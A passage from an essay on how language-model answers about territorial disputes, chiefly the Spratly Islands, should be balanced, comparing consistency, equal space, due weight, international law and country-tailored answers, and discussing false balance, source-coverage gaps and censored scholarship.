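M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M(x | K) is the model's answer to question x from a user with characteristics K, such as a language or a location, and L is another set of characteristics. They compare their eight methods on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and find this one lacking only in user agency, because nobody can get an answer tailored to them.

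If a chatbot gives the same answer in every language, two people who argue about the islands after asking it at least start from the same facts. Researchers can also test for consistency without agreeing on what a fair answer is. But a consistent model could still answer "China" in every language when asked who owns the islands.

Defenders of consistency across languages can reply that it is a minimum, and that another standard has to determine the content. That seems right, as long as developers carry sound evidence from one language's answer over to the others instead of dropping it. The wording and suggested reading can still vary. For example, an answer in Vietnamese can call the Spratly Islands Truong Sa and recommend a book in Vietnamese.

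### Equal space for each claimant

Here each government gets one sentence, in alphabetical order:

> Brunei claims a reef on its continental shelf. China claims all the islands on historical grounds. Malaysia claims those on its continental shelf. The Philippines claims many of them, arguing that they belonged to nobody after Japan gave them up. Taiwan and Vietnam also claim them all on historical grounds.

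There is good evidence that people like answers of this kind. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. More exactly, they consider only answers for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among those, they pick the one with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores.

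In one study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 domestic issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with one paragraph for each side scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal one. One-sided answers scored only slightly higher with the side they favoured, at 0.74 and 0.75. The two-paragraph answer came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer came closest on more than 15%.

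Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Who owns an island is partly a factual and legal question. This dispute also has more than two sides, and the result depends on which sides are counted. If each claimant gets equal space, Brunei, which claims one reef and occupies nothing, gets as much as Vietnam, which holds 27 features. China and Taiwan make much the same historical argument, so it appears twice, and Beijing would object to Taiwan having a separate sentence.

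Counting people instead of governments would be worse. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes "distributional" pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If that population were everyone in the six claimants, and all of them backed their own government, the model would answer "China" about 84% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which population a general chatbot should match.

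Still, giving governments unequal space requires someone to decide which ones matter more, and even with equal space, readers can see from the wording that a claim to one reef is smaller than a claim to the whole group. Equal space works well for listing who claims what, but much less well for reporting the evidence. Adding more views also doesn't always make an answer look more neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that found a moderate negative correlation between the share of legitimate viewpoints an answer covered and its political neutrality.

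### Due weight

Under the original version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors were to present ideas so that supporters and opponents could both agree with the text. Editors now follow a more specific rule called due weight. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, articles should cover the views published in reliable sources "in rough proportion to the prominence of each view", and can leave out those of tiny minorities. The best sources have professional checking of facts and arguments, and in history these are usually peer-reviewed scholarship.

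A model that weighed views in this way might answer:

> Scholars disagree about which government has the best claim. China, Taiwan and Vietnam rely mostly on historical evidence. Many legal scholars who write in English doubt that old maps and fishing voyages prove ownership, because courts look mainly for continuous acts of government.

The main advantage of due weight is that repeating a claim doesn't give it more weight. If a foreign ministry publishes the same statement on a thousand websites, it is still one government's position. In principle, a careful historian with a document that undercuts the statement can outweigh all of those copies.

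Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, considers this the opposite of neutral. He argues that terms such as "false balance" and "equal validity" let editors favour some views over others, whatever the general population thinks. This objection is weak on questions of fact, since a popular belief about who fished around Itu Aba in 1930 is not evidence of who did. But Sanger is right that someone has to decide which sources are reliable before anyone can weigh them, and that this decision can be biased. Editors at least list their sources, so readers can argue with the choice, whereas a language model that learned what most scholars think from its training corpus can't provide such a list.

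### International law and court findings

A model could instead report what courts and UN bodies have decided:

> No court or tribunal has ruled on who owns the Spratly Islands. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal found that China has no legal basis to claim historic rights to resources within the nine-dash line, and that no Spratly feature generates an exclusive economic zone. China rejects the award.

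This answer depends less on the developer's judgement than the others do, because anyone can look up the award and its reasons. The procedure also gave the absent party some protection. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, when China stayed away, the tribunal had to satisfy itself that the Philippine claims were well founded in fact and law, so it questioned the Philippines, appointed its own experts and sent both governments the historical records it had found. The Convention also lets a tribunal settle disputes about its own jurisdiction. China's rejection of the award is therefore an important fact about China's policy, but it doesn't have the same legal standing as the award.

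Chinese officials have criticised the award because none of the five arbitrators came from Asia, but China could have appointed one of them and chose not to. The bigger difficulty is that the law doesn't answer the user's question of who owns the territory. International courts generally need both governments' consent to decide that, so either government can keep a dispute out of court indefinitely, and the one that already holds the territory has the least reason to agree.

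How much this matters depends on the dispute. On Crimea, the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11 in March 2014, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity, so a model that follows international law has a fairly definite answer. The vote is not a court judgment, though, and it shows how many governments agreed rather than how strong the arguments were. On the Spratlys, a model can report the tribunal's findings as settled and use another standard for ownership.

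### Answers that depend on the user's country

Online maps show different borders in different countries, and a chatbot could do the same with text.

A user in Hanoi might read in a model's answer that the Truong Sa islands belong to Vietnam and form part of Khanh Hoa province. A user in Manila might read that the Kalayaan Island Group belongs to the Philippines and is a municipality of Palawan province, and a user in London might read that six governments claim some or all of the Spratly Islands.

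This would keep the company within local law, match what users see on their own official forms and school exams, and avoid imposing one country's idea of neutrality on everyone else. Fisher and colleagues discuss a similar approach they call reflective neutrality, in which a system mirrors the user's bias. They rate it well on usefulness and user agency but badly on safety and fairness, partly because it may reinforce what people already believe.

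Inferring users' opinions from the country they are in makes the problem worse, because people in the same country can disagree. A Vietnamese dissident, a Chinese tourist and a Filipino lawyer asking in Hanoi would all get the Vietnamese government's official position, and none of them would learn from the answer that anyone disputes it.

Someone who favours local answers could propose that a model adapt only the practical parts, such as place names and warnings about local law, and state openly that the government's position is disputed. Or the model could adopt a particular point of view when the user asks for it, which Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. Either approach is much easier to defend than silently changing which country the model names as a territory's owner, although some governments would object even to the word "disputed".

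### Where the five answers part

| Standard | Does the answer name an owner? | Same answer in Hanoi and Beijing? | What would a newly found document change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same substance in every language | It could name any owner, or none | Yes | Nothing by itself |
| Equal space | No | Yes | Something, if a government adopts it |
| Due weight | Only if reliable sources largely agree | Yes | Something, once reliable sources discuss it |
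| International law | No, because no court has ruled | Yes | Something, if a court relies on it |
| User's country | Yes, for users in a claimant country | No | Nothing |

The first four are compatible. A model could list the claims evenly, report what the tribunal settled, give the historical evidence its due weight and do all this in every language. A model that named a different owner in each country would break at least the first.

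The last column matters most for the imaginary historian in Hanoi, because only due weight gives scholarship a direct role in the answer. Under equal space, the historian's findings are included only if a government finds them useful. Due weight is therefore the best of the five standards for neglected scholarship, but it is also the one most weakened when that scholarship is missing.

### When one side's claim is false

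In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners, thousands of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. When German troops announced in 1943 that they had found the graves, the Soviet government blamed the Germans. In 1944 a Soviet commission reported that German forces had carried out the killings in 1941, and the government maintained this until 1990. In 1992 Russia released the Politburo's order for the executions.

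An answer would mislead readers about who committed the murders if it gave the Polish account and the old Soviet account a paragraph each, even if it treated them evenly in tone and length. Translating that answer faithfully into every language would mislead readers of those languages too.

Journalists call this false balance. The best-known example comes from Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's 2004 study of climate coverage in leading American newspapers. In just over half of 636 articles, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it, though scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. *A dangerous balancing act* notes the irony that this bias usually comes from a serious effort to avoid bias, and quotes the journalist Boyce Rensberger's alternative of "apportioning weight according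 to the balance of evidence". *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 medical review, finds the same problem in coverage of the US president's warnings about the painkiller in September 2025, where some reports treated the president and the scientists as equally valid sides.

Giving the better-supported side more space may not be enough. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments in which 887 people watched a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. The debate had either three advocates of the vaccine and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier. There was no evidence that outnumbering the denier reduced the damage to people's attitudes, but explaining false balance to the audience beforehand did reduce it.

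The participants were highly educated and the subject was medicine, so the finding applies to international disputes only by analogy. It still suggests that a model should say outright that the Soviet account of Katyn is false, rather than expect readers to infer this from four sentences on one side and one on the other.

Models don't necessarily present false balance when a user pushes them. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who expressed scepticism about science, and none of the models resorted to false balance. Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting a scientific consensus, and Mistral hardly changed. But models are trained on a great deal of English text about the consensus on well-known scientific questions. They may be less steady on a historical claim if the research that refutes it is mostly in another language.

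Some definitions of balance don't allow for claims that are popular but false. Sorensen and colleagues propose that a model should present every "reasonable" answer. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition is a problem for disputes between states, because a government that controls schools and newspapers can persuade millions of people of something untrue, which would then count as reasonable without any evidence. Sorensen and colleagues do allow for additional restrictions, and they suggest stating how much support each answer has. It would be simpler to let popularity count on questions of value and require evidence on questions of fact.

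The Spratlys are a less clear-cut case. The arbitral tribunal found that sailors and fishermen from China and other countries had used the islands, but it saw no evidence that China alone had ever controlled the sea around them or the resources in it. A model can accurately report that finding, which leaves open the possibility that a historian will find such evidence. It shouldn't present exclusive Chinese control as one of two equally good accounts. It also shouldn't treat the claim as disproved, like the Soviet claim about Katyn, which the Soviet state's own files contradicted.

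### How due weight inherits the gap in the index

Suppose a developer measures the prominence of a view by counting the works that support it in a scholarly index. If *n* is the number of works written in a language, *c* the share of them that the index covers, and *p* the share of them that support the view, then

measured weight = Σ(n × c × p) ÷ Σ(n × c)

with each sum running over all the languages. An invented example shows what can go wrong. There are 100 serious works on who used the Spratlys before the war, 50 in English and 50 in Vietnamese. The view in question has the support of 10% of the English works and 60% of the Vietnamese ones, so 35 of the 100 works support it.

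| Coverage of English works | Coverage of Vietnamese works | Measured weight of the view |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 35% |
| 100% | 37.5% | 24% |
| 90% | 10% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% |

The second row uses the earlier rough estimate that a non-English article in OpenAlex is 0.375 times as likely as an English one to reach Common Corpus. In the third row, a view held in more than a third of the literature looks like a small-minority view, even though every article has been judged correctly. An editor or model that applied the due-weight rule perfectly to this index would still give that view too little weight.

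The distortion appears only if works in different languages reach different conclusions. If 35% of the works in each language supported the view, the index could omit every Vietnamese article without changing the measured weight, although readers would still lose the evidence in those articles. Nobody has counted how many works on the Spratlys support each view in each language, so the distortion could be large or close to zero.

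Rules about which sources to prefer can widen the gap. Under English Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors should choose an English source over a non-English one of equal quality and relevance, which is sensible for readers who want to check a reference. Editors also should not rely on machine translations of non-English sources in contentious articles, so citing a Vietnamese article on the Spratlys takes an editor who reads Vietnamese. Surprising claims need several high-quality sources, which keeps out hoaxes but also delays the inclusion of real archival discoveries until other scholars have written about them.

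Checking other language editions of Wikipedia doesn't give an independent count either. *MegaWika* (2023), a study of the web pages that Wikipedia articles cite, found that 11% of the English edition's online citations were to pages in other languages. In 49 other editions combined, 48% of the citations were to English pages and 33% to pages in the edition's own language. Most of these pages are probably not scholarship, but the figures show how an article in Khmer or Pashto can rely on English sources.

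Replacing the index with an expert-written list of views moves the problem to the choice of experts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about tests of whether a model covers the views it should, since the results depend on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. It recommends checking automated judges against people, especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judges. For the Spratlys, those people would have to include some who have read the Vietnamese and Chinese literature.

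### Is the gap an injustice?

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways of wronging people as sources of knowledge. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. Fricker's example is a woman who suffered sexual harassment before the term existed.

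A reviewer who dismisses a journal because it comes from Hanoi commits what Fricker calls testimonial injustice. Fricker points out that prejudice can also silence people before they speak, because nobody asks for their opinion. This happens when an English-speaking specialist assumes that Vietnamese journals contain only propaganda and never looks at them.

But many articles disappear for reasons that don't involve a prejudiced listener, such as a dead link. Fricker set aside the unfair distribution of information and education because she saw nothing distinctively epistemic about it. David Coady disagreed in 2010, arguing that people can also suffer an epistemic injustice when others unfairly leave them ignorant. On his view, the gap could be an injustice to a reader in Manila who never learns what is in the Vietnamese articles, as well as to the historian who wrote them.

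Two other criticisms fit this case well. Rebecca Mason objected in 2011 that marginalised people often understand their own situation well, and that the dominant group lacks that understanding. Similarly, Vietnamese historians know what their colleagues have written, but English-speaking readers don't. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2012 that individual virtue, Fricker's main remedy, can't correct injustices that come from the way institutions work. Nobody who builds a training corpus listens to a historian in person, so there is no point at which a fairer listener would help, but better rules for indexing, scanning and filtering might.

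Fricker's ideas explain why the omission could matter morally even if it never changed a model's answer, but they don't show that the missing work is correct. They also fit individual scholars better than governments. Chinese officials often complain that Western countries have too much "discourse power", but a state with its own international broadcaster can make itself heard far more easily than a historian nobody reads. The case for including the historian's work rests on its evidence, whichever government it suits.

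### Testing the repairs

The most obvious fix is to search for the claimants' own scholarship. In tests by Li and colleagues, models answered more consistently when given Wikipedia passages in several languages, though nobody has tried this with journals. GPT-4o judged only 21.5% of the retrieved passages to be directly about a territory's status, and it often disagreed with human readers about which claimant those passages supported. The researchers found this labelling subjective for both the model and people. A system that tries to collect one Chinese, one Vietnamese and one Philippine viewpoint may therefore sort them wrongly. It might also return three official statements. Searching for a specific piece of evidence, such as records of who lived on Itu Aba in the 1930s, makes scholarly work more likely to appear ahead of foreign ministry statements.

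Attributing a view to its source takes only a few words. "Vietnam's foreign ministry says" and "a historian in Hanoi argues from French colonial files" give the reader very different reasons to believe a claim. But attribution can also make a fact look like opinion. "According to the Philippines, the tribunal rejected China's historic rights" makes a public ruling sound like one side's view. A label such as "state-affiliated" can likewise make sound archival work seem less credible, so the model should describe the evidence as well as the researcher's employer.

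A model could also state what it did not consult. Fisher and colleagues propose something similar for whole systems, a "political nutrition label" that lists a model's leanings and their sources, with separate versions for different countries and languages. They warn that a model can still sway people who know it is biased. The vaccination experiments are slightly more encouraging, since a specific warning did help there. Readers will probably stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, as they do with most disclaimers. A search system can base its disclosure on a record of the languages it searched, but a model that answers from its training alone has no reliable way to identify what it missed.

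Another approach is to warn the model instead of the user. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) adds an instruction saying that the retrieved documents may favour one side, and that the model should ignore length and strong language and weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. This could help if ten retrieved pages come from one government and one from another. If one side has no good evidence, as with Katyn, weighing both sides equally risks false balance. And since the model is allowed to use only the retrieved documents, the instruction can't supply evidence from an article that the search didn't find.

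Together, the repairs might produce something like this, with the imaginary article included:

> No court has decided who owns the Spratly Islands. China, Taiwan and Vietnam claim all of them, and Brunei, Malaysia and the Philippines claim some. In 2016 a tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over resources in much of the surrounding sea, a ruling China does not accept. The tribunal also found that no stable community had lived on the islands. A historian in Hanoi disputes part of that finding, citing French colonial files. This answer used sources in English and Vietnamese, but none in Chinese.

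The answer is longer than most people want and has a serious gap, noted in its last sentence. But it gives the reader something to check, and a Chinese speaker would know where to look next.

### Would more scholarship from censored systems help?

Collecting more scholarship from China and Vietnam seems an obvious way to improve the balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that training a model on more text from a population should help it represent that population. Much of the work scholars do in censored systems also gives censors no reason to interfere. An article on typhoons and fishing boats in the 1920s may contain better evidence about the Spratlys than anything written to defend a claim. Excluding all scholarship from these countries because the state controls some of it would leave outsiders to write the region's history and punish scholars who take risks to publish honest work.

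On the other hand, a larger sample doesn't help if someone has already removed the dissenting part. Let *p* be the share of works that would support the official position if everyone could publish freely, and let *k* be the chance that a dissenting work gets published, relative to a conforming one. Then

published share = p ÷ [p + k(1 − p)]

Suppose 60% of works would support the official position, but a dissenting work is one-twentieth as likely to be published. Supporting works would then make up 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40), or about 97%, of what is published. Collecting ten times as many articles would leave that share at about 97%. In 1980, adding every Soviet publication on Katyn to a corpus would have made a count of historians' opinions less accurate.

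Work from a censored system can supply documents, measurements and arguments that others can check. The decisive document on Katyn, for example, came out of a Soviet archive. But such work can't show how many scholars freely accept the official position, so it shouldn't count as evidence of scholarly support for that position. An article that contradicts the government under censorship deserves particular attention, because its author had good reasons to keep quiet.

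A careful historian can keep the two uses apart, and a retrieval system might too if the model can see who published each article and under what restrictions. Separating them is harder in pretraining, because every repetition of the official position affects what the model learns, even if the developer added the articles only for their footnotes.
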